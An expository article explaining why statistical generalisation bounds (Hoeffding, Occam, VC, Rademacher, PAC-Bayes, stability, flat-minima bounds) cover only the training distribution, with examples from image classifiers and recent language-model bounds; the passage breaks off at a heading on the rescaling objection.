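# Why generalisation bounds hold within one distribution and not under distribution shift

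## Training data, test data and what it means to generalise

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Such theorems come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule inferred from examples will hold for further examples. The standard bounds assume that the new data come from the same probability distribution as the training data. In practice the distribution often changes, as when a hospital buys a different scanner or a conservation project moves its cameras to a different valley. Researchers call this distribution shift. When it happens, the standard bounds place no limit on the model's error on the new data, because they only cover data from the original distribution.

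### A learning problem

A developer building a program to label photographs as "cat" or "dog" might collect several thousand photographs taken in parks and gardens, have people label them, and fit a model to the result. Customers might then use the program on photographs of animals on sofas and kitchen floors. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) provides real data of this kind, with natural photographs of 410 classes of object sorted by context, so that a researcher can train on dogs in one setting and test on dogs in another. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example of the problem, in which a recognition service labelled cows correctly on an alpine pasture but missed them on a beach.

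Each example is a photograph x with its correct label y. A model, or hypothesis, is a function h that returns a label h(x) for every possible photograph. The learner picks h from a fixed set called the hypothesis class, such as all the functions that a neural network of a given design can compute with some setting of its weights. A loss function ℓ scores each answer. The simplest one for classification, the zero-one loss, is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one.

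The theory treats the photographs as random. The training distribution P describes which labelled photographs the developer tends to collect, and how often; the test distribution Q does the same for the photographs customers supply. The risk of h is its average loss over the whole of a distribution:

R_P(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) when (x, y) comes from P

and R_Q(h) is the same average over Q. Under the zero-one loss, R_Q(h) is simply the probability that the program mislabels a customer's photograph. Nobody can compute either risk exactly, because nobody possesses the whole of P or Q. What the developer can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on a finite sample S of n labelled photographs:

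R_S(h) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

When S is the training sample, this is the training error.

To connect R_S(h) with R_P(h), the theory assumes that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each photograph is a separate draw from the same P. Ten frames from one burst of the same running dog are not independent. A collection that begins in summer and ends in snow is not identically distributed, at least if the order matters. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) object that nobody can verify such assumptions even in principle, since P is a theoretical construct and only the finite samples are real. They prefer to compare two samples directly, and bound the error on the new sample by the error on the old one plus a term for how dissimilar the two are. They use probability only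 at the end, as one possible reason to expect the dissimilarity to be small. They acknowledge that some standard results are hard to treat this way, including the PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern averages over many models. Their version is useful here mainly because it makes explicit an assumption that both approaches need, which is that future data will resemble past data.

The support of a distribution is roughly the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. More exactly, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define a point as belonging to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If the developer's source never yields an indoor picture, a picture of a cat on a sofa lies outside the support of P but inside the support of Q. If one in fifty of the developer's photographs were taken inside a house, the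 two supports could overlap, although P and Q would still differ a great deal.

### Three parts of the test risk

The developer knows the training error and wants to know the risk under Q. The two differ by a sum of two gaps:

R_Q(h) = R_S(h) + [R_P(h) − R_S(h)] + [R_Q(h) − R_P(h)]

test risk = training error + sampling gap + shift gap

The equation holds for every model and every pair of distributions, because R_S(h) and R_P(h) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2% of its training photographs, 5% of all outdoor photographs and 30% of indoor ones. Then the sampling gap is 3 percentage points, the shift gap is 25, and 2 + 3 + 25 = 30.

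A standard generalisation bound is an upper limit on the sampling gap that holds with high probability over the draw of the sample, and it does not involve Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore writes the risk under Q as the risk under P plus a separate term for the change of distribution, and assigns only the first to classical theory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a related three-way split when they rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks. Because they compare two test sets, their split replaces the training error with an "adaptivity gap", the effect of years of tuning models to the old test set. They stress that the part due to the change of distribution is systematic, not random. With 10,000 new images, chance alone would shift the measured accuracy by about one percentage point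 in either direction, at 95% confidence, which is far too little to explain the drops of 11 to 14 points that they found on ImageNet.

More data from P reduces only the sampling gap. For a single model fixed in advance, the average of n independent zero-one losses has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 photographs and a twentieth of a point for a million. The calculation is more complicated when a learner chooses its model after seeing the data, but the gap still shrinks as n grows if the hypothesis class is not too rich. The shift gap does not depend on n, because it is the difference between two averages over complete distributions. A developer with an unlimited supply of outdoor photographs could determine R_P(h) exactly, but it would still differ from R_Q(h) by 25 points.

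A larger sample may, however, lead the learner to a different h, whose shift gap may be larger or much smaller. We can't tell which from the reasoning about samples. Adding indoor photographs to the training set is different because it changes P itself.

### Ways for the distribution to change

A distribution over photographs x and their labels y can be factored in two ways. We can draw a photograph and then its label, p(x) × p(y|x), or draw a label and then a photograph that fits it, p(y) × p(x|y). The usual names for kinds of shift are based on which factor changes and which stays the same.

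Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), does not. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats on lawns might be tested on photographs of cats on sofas, where the correct label is still "cat". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is tested on cartoons.

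Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of photographs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as motivation: diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. For the animal classifier, label shift would occur if 80% of the developer's photographs showed dogs and only 40% of the customers' did, with the settings otherwise alike. The shift matters most for ambiguous pictures. A blurred shape that is equally common among cat photographs and dog photographs is a dog with probability 80% in the first collection and 40% in the second, so the best guess changes from dog to cat even though both animals look the same as before.

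Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Suppose the developer's annotators labelled every picture containing both a cat and a dog as "dog", but the customers expect "cat". A model that reproduces the annotators' rule perfectly will be wrong on all such pictures when the customers use it.

Actual shifts are seldom purely covariate shift or purely label shift. Moving the classifier indoors brings new backgrounds and probably more cats. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) says the covariate and label assumptions are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with. It notes the criticism that neither is enough alone for common tasks, and studies a broader kind of shift that arises when one follows the other. Zhao warns that calling a change "covariate shift" does not show that it is one, and that the term is useful only if p(y|x)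 is stable.

This stability can be impossible to check. Where P gives no probability to a region, the conditional p(y|x) is arbitrary, because changing its values there does not alter P. Chen and Xia conclude that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the supports do not match. If the outdoor collection contains no sofas, P does not determine whether the outdoor labelling rule agrees with the indoor one on pictures of sofas. People can easily judge whether the rules agree, but they do so using their own knowledge of cats, not P.

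### Three meanings of "interpolation"

"Interpolation" has at least three meanings in the literature on distribution shift. It can mean that a test point lies geometrically among the training points, that it comes from the same distribution as they do, or that the model fits the training data exactly. The common view that neural networks are good at interpolation and bad at extrapolation is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which meaning it uses.

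Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the geometric meaning of interpolation and extrapolation. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point falls inside the hull or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise.

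In high dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of the sample. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a new point nearly always lies farther out than the others in some direction. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. If the sample has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, the chance that a new point lands in the hull tends to zero as d grows. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

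Balestriero and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if photographs lie on a thin curved surface of few dimensions instead of filling a ball uniformly, because the difficulty depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. In their simulations, even a one-dimensional curve required exponentially many samples if it wound through many dimensions. They also examined a network trained on ImageNet that represents each picture by 512 numbers. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, between 90% and 95% of test images lay in the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With 30 numbers, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. Because networks perform well on such test images, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate how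 well a model generalises.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes the choice of space. Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, to compress the activity of the 128-unit last hidden layer in small image classifiers. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull of the training data. Closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes both sides as probably right, which is plausible because they measured different spaces.

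This definition of extrapolation doesn't affect the standard bounds, which assume that training and test points are drawn from one distribution and use no notion of distance, direction or hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that, on the hull definition, data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even in the i.i.d. case. A new outdoor photograph drawn from P may lie outside the hull of the earlier ones, but its loss still counts towards R_P(h). Conversely, the pixel-by-pixel average of two of those earlier photographs lies inside the hull by definition, though P may never produce such an image. Being outside the hull is therefore different from being outside the distribution, and even if networks extrapolate beyond the hull on every test image, it doesn't follow that the guarantees extend to indoor photographs.

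The remaining meaning of interpolation concerns the model, not the test point. Raginsky and Recht say that a learning algorithm interpolates a sample if it achieves zero error on it, and Balestriero and colleagues explicitly distinguish this usage from their own. When a model interpolates in this sense, the first term of the identity is zero, so the test risk consists of the sampling gap and the shift gap, either of which can take any value.

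The shift gap can be large, zero or negative, so the lack of a guarantee does not mean the classifier will fail. If the classifier relies on ears and muzzles, and these are as visible on a sofa as on a lawn, R_Q(h) may equal R_P(h). If people take sharper pictures of their pets at home, R_Q(h) may be lower. In Liang and Zou's experiments, accuracy was 98.1% on cats photographed with a tap, a context held out of training, but 24% on dogs photographed with a shelf when the training dogs had all appeared with boats or surfboards. A bound on R_P(h) would not have distinguished the two cases in advance, because that requires information about Q or an assumption about how Q relates to P.

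## How a generalisation bound is proved, and where it assumes one distribution

The proof of the simplest generalisation bound uses two inequalities. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent losses is likely to differ from its expected value, and the union bound extends that limit from one model to many. The test data enter the proof only through a separate equation, which sets the expected training error of a fixed model equal to its risk R_P(h). More elaborate bounds measure complexity differently but rely on the same equation.

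### A bound for one fixed model

Suppose the developer of the cat-and-dog program has finished a model h and then collects n new labelled photographs from P. Let Z_i be the loss on photograph i, a number between 0 and 1, and let μ_i be its expected value. Write Z̄ and μ̄ for the averages of the Z_i and the μ_i. The worrying case is that Z̄ falls well below μ̄, because the model then looks better than it is. For any positive numbers s and t:

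Pr[μ̄ − Z̄ ≥ t] ≤ e^(−snt) × E[e^(s(μ₁ − Z₁) + … + s(μₙ − Zₙ))]

= e^(−snt) × E[e^(s(μ₁ − Z₁))] × … × E[e^(s(μₙ − Zₙ))]

≤ e^(−snt) × e^(ns²/8)

= e^(−2nt²), on choosing s = 4t

The proof starts with Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity with expected value m reaches the level a with probability at most m/a. The expectation then splits into a product because the losses are independent. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor: if a random quantity X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, then E[e^(sX)] ≤ e^(s²/8). The last step chooses the s that minimises the resulting bound.

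So far nothing connects μ̄ with the risk. The connection is that every photograph comes from P, so every μ_i is the average loss of h over P:

**μ̄ = E[R_S(h)] = R_P(h)**

This is the line that needs a shared distribution. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t then gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_P(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

For 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.012. If the model mislabels 4% of the sample, the developer can state with 95% confidence that it mislabels at most 5.2% of photographs from P. The 95% confidence means that a bound calculated this way would be false for at most one in twenty samples drawn from P.

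This result is the test-set bound. It does not depend on the model's size or how it was trained, but it requires a sample that had no influence on the choice of h. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) likewise notes that Hoeffding's inequality suffices for a test set independent of the training data, whereas a proof for the training set needs a union bound.

### From one model to many

An example shows why the training set is different. If 1,000 classifiers each label ten photographs by independent coin tosses, every classifier has a risk of 50%, but there is a 62% chance that at least one labels all ten correctly. When one does, a learner that keeps the best classifier has a training error of zero.

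*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the problem in terms of bad datasets. A dataset is bad for a model if the model's training error on it is far from the model's risk. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for any one model, drawing a bad dataset is unlikely. But different models can have different bad datasets. If these sets barely overlap, most datasets may be bad for some model, possibly the one the learner picks.

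The union bound deals with this by adding up the probabilities of all the bad sets, since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Before seeing any data, we give each model h in a countable class a weight π(h), such that the weights sum to at most 1. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats δ as a budget to distribute among the models, so that the sample may be unrepresentative for h with probability at most π(h)δ. Putting π(h)δ in place of δ in the test-set bound, and summing the failure probabilities, gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every model in the class at once:

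R_P(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √[(ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

Since the bound holds for all the models at once, it holds for whichever one the learner picks, by whatever method. It is called the "Occam's razor bound" because the weights are usually chosen to be larger for models with shorter descriptions. If each model is described by a binary codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then by Kraft's inequality the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. So π(h) = 2^(−length of h's codeword) is a permissible weight, and each bit of description adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator.

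The margins at 95% confidence are as follows. The last row corresponds to a network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each.

| Model | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One model, fixed in advance | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| Chosen from the data, described in 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Chosen from the data, described in 32 million bits | 33 | 3.3 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound in the last row is vacuous. A useful bound needs far fewer than one bit per training example. Other inequalities can improve the constants. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) takes the same approach but replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a relative Chernoff bound, which gives a smaller margin when the error rate is low.

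### What the shared distribution does in the proof

If the customers' photographs come from Q, every step above is still valid, and the proof still bounds R_P(h). To bound R_Q(h) instead, it would need E[R_S(h)] = R_Q(h), which is false unless the shift gap is zero, whichever inequality the proof uses.

Hoeffding's inequality does not require the photographs to come from the same distribution. If photograph i comes from its own distribution P_i, then μ_i is the risk of h on P_i, and the sample average still concentrates, with the same margin, on the average of those risks. Suppose the developer deliberately collects 8,000 outdoor and 2,000 indoor photographs, and h mislabels 5% of outdoor photographs and 30% of indoor ones. The expected error on the sample is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, and 10,000 independent photographs will give a figure close to that. This figure is right for customers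 who supply the same mixture, but 20 points too low for customers who photograph their pets only indoors.

Independence keeps the sample average close to its expected value, and the shared distribution ensures that this expected value is the quantity the developer cares about. One recent proof uses Hoeffding's inequality both with and without identical distributions. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of language models whose answers are partly random, so they have to control an average over questions and an average over the possible answers to each question. For the answers, they hold the questions fixed. Scores on hard and easy questions then have different distributions, but Hoeffding's inequality still applies because, as they note, it needs only independence and bounded values. For the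 questions, they assume a single distribution because they want to bound accuracy on questions that nobody has yet asked.

Textbooks often call bounds of this kind "distribution-free", meaning that the proof works for any P, including an unknown one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines a generalisation bound as one that must hold for every distribution, with high probability over a sample from that distribution. The same distribution supplies the sample and defines the risk. The developer can therefore apply the bound to outdoor or indoor photographs with a sample of the same kind, but cannot use this bound to limit the risk on indoor photographs from an outdoor sample.

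### The same equation in other bounds

The sum over models does not work as it stands for networks with real-valued weights, because the class of such networks is uncountable. Several other families of bounds avoid this problem by replacing ln(1/π(h)) with a different measure of how freely the learner can fit its data.

**VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but no set of four points can be divided in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension of these lines is 3. An infinite class with a small VC dimension behaves like a finite class on a finite set of points, because it can label them in relatively few ways. If the class has VC dimension d, it can label 2n points (with 2n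 at least d) in at most (2en/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. When d is small, this is far fewer than the 2^(2n) possible labellings.

To use this fact, the proof has to remove R_P(h), which depends on every photograph P could produce. It introduces a second, imaginary sample S′ of n examples from P, usually called a ghost sample. Because E[R_S′(h)] = R_P(h), a model whose training error is far from its risk will probably also have very different errors on S and S′, so the proof can compare those two errors instead, which depend on only 2n points. The two samples have the same distribution, so swapping their i-th examples leaves all probabilities unchanged, and a large difference between the two errors is as improbable as a lopsided run of coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that probability for each labelling, and the union bound adds these bounds over all the labellings.

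**Rademacher complexity** measures how well a class can fit noise. Attach a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each example, find the function in the class whose losses correlate best with the signs, and average that best correlation over the signs and the samples. Mądry, Chepurko and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, give the resulting bound on the sampling gap as twice the Rademacher complexity plus 3√[ln(1/δ)/n]. The complexity term comes from a ghost sample again. Writing z_i and z′_i for the i-th examples of S and S′, and "max" for the largest value over all h in the class:

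E max [R_P(h) − R_S(h)] ≤ E max (1/n) Σ [ℓ(h, z′_i) − ℓ(h, z_i)]

= E max (1/n) Σ σ_i [ℓ(h, z′_i) − ℓ(h, z_i)]

≤ 2 × Rademacher complexity

The inequality at the top replaces R_P(h) with the expected error on the ghost sample. The signs can then be inserted because flipping one swaps z_i and z′_i, which have the same distribution. To bound R_Q(h) instead, one could draw the ghost sample from Q, and the top inequality would still hold with R_Q(h) in place of R_P(h). But the signs could no longer be inserted, because swapping an outdoor photograph with an indoor one changes the joint distribution of the two samples.

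**PAC-Bayes bounds** concern a learner that draws its model at random from a posterior ρ, which may depend on the data, and they compare ρ with a prior π that may not. In the form that Mądry and colleagues give, with the notation adapted, the average sampling gap under ρ is at most

√[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

with probability at least 1 − δ. KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over models drawn from ρ. It is large when ρ concentrates on models that π considered improbable, and a flat minimum can help to keep it small. The proof uses a general inequality: for any function φ of the model, the average of φ under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under π. Taking φ to be a multiple of the squared sampling gap leaves an average over the prior. Since π does not depend on the sample, one can take each h as fixed and average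 over samples, and the calculation is again the one for a single fixed model, with E[R_S(h)] = R_P(h). If ρ puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence equals ln(1/π(h)), and the description-length bound returns, apart from a small logarithmic term.

The notation in PAC-Bayes bounds can be misleading. Many authors, including Mądry and colleagues, write P for the prior and Q for the posterior, so a divergence between P and Q compares two distributions over models. It does not account for a difference between the training data and the test data.

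**Algorithmic stability** is a property of the training procedure, not of the hypothesis class. A procedure A is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss of the resulting model, on any input, by at most ε. Mądry and colleagues give a short proof that the expected sampling gap is then at most ε. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training sample with z_i replaced by a fresh example z′_i from P. The model A(S) meets z_i as a member of its own training sample, and the model A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) meets z′_i in exactly the same position, so the two have the same expected loss:

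E[ℓ(A(S), z_i)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′_i)]

By stability, the right-hand side differs by at most ε from E[ℓ(A(S), z′_i)], which is the expected risk of A(S) because A(S) was not trained on z′_i. Averaging over i gives the result. The displayed equation depends on z_i and z′_i having the same distribution. If z′_i came from Q, S⁽ⁱ⁾ would contain one indoor photograph among outdoor ones, and stability alone would not bound the gap between the training error and the indoor risk.

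### Why the older bounds were vacuous for neural networks

Even for test data from P, these bounds long gave no useful numbers for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues (2017), whose experiment Mądry and colleagues summarise, showed why. They trained image classifiers on standard datasets, then trained the same networks by the same procedure with random labels in place of the correct ones. Training error reached 0% in both cases. CIFAR10 has ten classes, and a classifier trained on random labels can only guess on new images, so its test error and sampling gap are both about 90%.

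A bound that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples has to hold for random labels as well as real ones, so it must allow a gap of 90 points for both, even though the network trained on real labels generalises well. The class fits random signs almost perfectly, so by definition its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum. The experiment does not show whether a bound could be tighter if it took into account which functions training finds.

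Many researchers tried this by replacing the number of parameters with the size of the trained weights, or their distance from the starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two such bounds on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained networks on different numbers of examples, m, stopping when each network fitted 99% of its training examples by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, but the bounds rose roughly as m^0.68, because the weight norms in them grew too fast for the larger sample size to offset. Bounds that rise with m cannot explain why more data reduce test error. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches, so the exponents are specific to this set-up.

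Uniform convergence requires a sample to be representative for all the models in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples, including a linear classifier with many parameters, in which this technique gives no useful bound however much one narrows the class. Even when they shrank the class as far as possible, to just the models that gradient descent produces, all with test error at most ε, the best two-sided uniform convergence bound was still at least 1 − ε. They attribute the failure to decision boundaries that are simple on the whole but have "microscopic complexities". PAC-Bayes bounds also became nearly vacuous in these examples. The result does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and it does not rule out useful bounds for other networks.

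### Bounds that work for language models

Useful bounds for large models have come mainly from the description-length bound, as researchers found ways to describe a trained network more briefly and to count more examples. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token, a word or piece of a word, as an example, where earlier work had counted documents. They evaluated publicly available versions of the LLaMA2 models, whose weights had been rounded to about two bits each, on 1.2 trillion tokens of text. Their bound on the rate of wrong next-token predictions was 58.3% for the model with 70 billion parameters and 47.5% for the model with 7 billion, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

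The larger model has the weaker guarantee because its description is longer. At two bits per weight, the description takes about 140 billion bits, and with 1.2 trillion examples the formula above gives a margin of roughly 0.20. The smaller model's margin is about 0.06.

Tokens within a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues used Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each term in a sequence to depend on the ones before it. It compares each loss with its expected value given the preceding text. As with the mixed collection of photographs, the average concentrates around the risk on the distributions that were sampled, which here are the distributions of the next token after each passage in the collection. The bound covers a fresh draw of the next token in those contexts but, as Lotfi and colleagues state, not new contexts. They also found that an estimate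 of the bounded quantity correlated strongly (97.9%) with accuracy on other language tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. The theorem does not imply this correlation, which is evidence about only one family of models.

Even with rounded weights, the description grows with the number of parameters, however little the model has learned. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode the training process instead of the weights. At each step, a student model samples candidate training texts, and a teacher model selects one so that the chosen text has the same distribution as the teacher's own output. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only records which one the teacher chose at each step. This takes few bits when the student's and teacher's distributions are similar. A decoder recovers the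 student exactly by repeating the training with the recorded choices.

For models with up to billions of parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this gave better bounds than rounding to four bits would give under the idealised assumption that rounding loses no accuracy. The bounds also tightened as the models grew, the opposite of the pattern for LLaMA2. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a dataset of 100 million tokens for many passes, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, consistent with the gradual overfitting they observed. The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher, on new text from the same source as the training data.

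Zhu and colleagues obtained bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method of training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it separately in four domains:

- mathematics, with 456,285 questions
- programming, with 504,885 tasks
- general knowledge, with 438,908 questions
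- translation of plain-language requests into SQL, a database language, with about 2.5 million requests

In each domain they first trained a teacher without limiting its size. They then trained a student to imitate it, allowing only 3,984 numbers in the student to differ from the base model, and rounded each to one of five levels. The complete description of a student's changes took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The 4 billion original weights add nothing to this length, because they were fixed before the training sample entered the calculation.

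Their first theorem treats the randomness in a model's answers as a separate supply of random numbers, so that an answer becomes a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the model. For n training questions, k answers to each and a description of C bits, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on P ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)]

The term 2 ln C accounts for the need to state the description's length. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a subset of 4,096 questions, with 64 answers to each, and added a further margin for using only a subset. In mathematics, where C was 7,726 bits, the formula gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points for the questions, 1.0 for the randomness of the answers and 2.2 for the use of a subset, for a total of 10.9. Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points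 below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy.

The bound can leave out the description length of the base model's weights only if those weights are independent of the training sample. This is hard to verify when the questions come from public datasets, which the base model's developers may have used. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state this condition and say they are not aware of their base models having been trained on their benchmarks. They studied safety judges, which are language models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe, with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the changes to a judge so small that the shortest description of them for an 8-billion-parameter judge was about 80 bits. On the largest of their four benchmarks, with 300,567 examples,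 their upper bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.9% to 22.6% across judges, and the measured test errors ranged from 16.2% to 21.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, needed at least 800,000 bits on that benchmark, and its bounds were vacuous.

A developer with enough labelled data can often get an equally good guarantee from the plain test-set bound. Lamb and colleagues compared their description-length bounds with a refined version of the test-set bound. The test-set bound became tighter than theirs once they held out about 10% of the training data on the two smallest benchmarks (792 and 1,344 examples), or about 1% on one with 28,984. The description-length bound has the advantage of leaving all the data available for training.

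### A bound for a different test distribution

Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem for test questions from an arbitrary distribution Q. It requires n′ new questions from Q, a program that can mark the answers to them, and a model chosen without reference to those questions. With k answers to each question, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy on Q ≥ measured accuracy on the new questions − (1 + 1/√k) × √[ln(2/δ) / (2n′)]

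The formula no longer contains the description length C, because the model is fixed before the new questions arrive, so the proof needs no union bound over models. It also omits the accuracy on P and the number of training questions. The central equation of the proof now sets the expected score on a sample from Q equal to the accuracy on Q. The theorem is therefore an ordinary test-set bound applied to Q, with an allowance for random answers, although its title refers to distribution shift. It would also hold for a model trained on something unrelated, or not trained at all.

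The margin is also smaller, at 2.4 points with 95% confidence for 4,096 questions and 64 answers to each. It was 10.9 points for mathematics on its own training distribution, where the bound had to allow for the student having been fitted to the questions.

Zhu and colleagues applied the theorem to all twelve ways of training in one of their four domains and testing in another. In nine of them, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy. The largest improvement was 25.9 points, for a student trained on mathematics and tested on general knowledge. The worst result was for a student trained on SQL and tested on mathematics, whose guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's, although the bound for SQL itself was the tightest of the four. Zhu and colleagues needed labelled questions from the new domain to tell these cases apart, so they list as a limitation that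 their bounds fail under a change of domain without such data.

Lamb and colleagues limit their guarantee for a safety judge in use in the same way. Their sample may contain adversarial prompts and attempts to break a model's safeguards, provided that later prompts come from the same mixture. The guarantee no longer applies if someone replaces the supervised model, changes its instructions or its method of generating text, or if users begin to send different prompts. If the judge stays the same, a new guarantee takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution.

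## What flat minima guarantee, and for which distribution

A flat minimum is a setting of the weights around which small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss. Many researchers expect models at flat minima to do well on new data, and some expect this even when the data come from a different distribution. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual intuition that new data change the loss surface slightly, and that in a wide valley the loss stays low after a slight change. PAC-Bayes bounds turn this intuition into a theorem when the new data come from the training distribution P. When the new data come from a different distribution Q, a model at a perfectly flat minimum can have an arbitrarily large risk.

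### From flatness to a bound

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average sampling gap of models drawn from a posterior ρ, and it tightens as the divergence KL(ρ‖π) from the prior shrinks. Suppose that training starts from weights w₀, chosen without reference to the data, and ends at a minimum w*. Let π be a Gaussian centred on w₀ and ρ a Gaussian centred on w*, both with standard deviation σ for every weight. (*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) has a similar set-up, but allows the two widths to differ.) The divergence is then

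KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w* − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

so doubling σ divides it by four. The cost is that a model drawn from ρ is a noisy copy of w*, which may fit the training data less well. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for small σ the cost depends on the second derivatives of the training loss:

average of R_S under ρ ≈ R_S(w*) + (σ²/2) × tr(H)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along all the weight axes. For a smooth loss between 0 and 1, putting both expressions into the PAC-Bayes bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to the error of the approximation,

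average of R_P under ρ ≤ R_S(w*) + (σ²/2) × tr(H) + √[(‖w* − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, δ is 0.05 and w* is 10 away from w₀. If tr(H) is 50, noise of σ = 0.02 adds 0.01 to the training loss, and the square-root term is 2.5, which makes the bound vacuous. If tr(H) is 0.5, noise of σ = 0.2 adds the same 0.01, and the square-root term falls to 0.25. The developer must choose σ before seeing the data, but can allow for trying 100 values by replacing δ with δ/100, which hardly changes the result.

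Flatness alone does not limit the sampling gap, because the bound also depends on the distance from w₀ and the sample size. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) gives convex problems in which some flat minimisers of the training loss overfit while others generalise well. The bound applies to the average over noisy copies of w*, not to w* itself.

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes a second family of flatness bounds, which start from the stability of the training procedure. In a one-dimensional valley with curvature a, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa at each step. If a is greater than 2/η, gradient descent moves away from the minimum, so a large step size rules out sharp minima. The bounds then limit the risk, again under P, of all sufficiently flat minima of the training loss.

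### The rescaling objection

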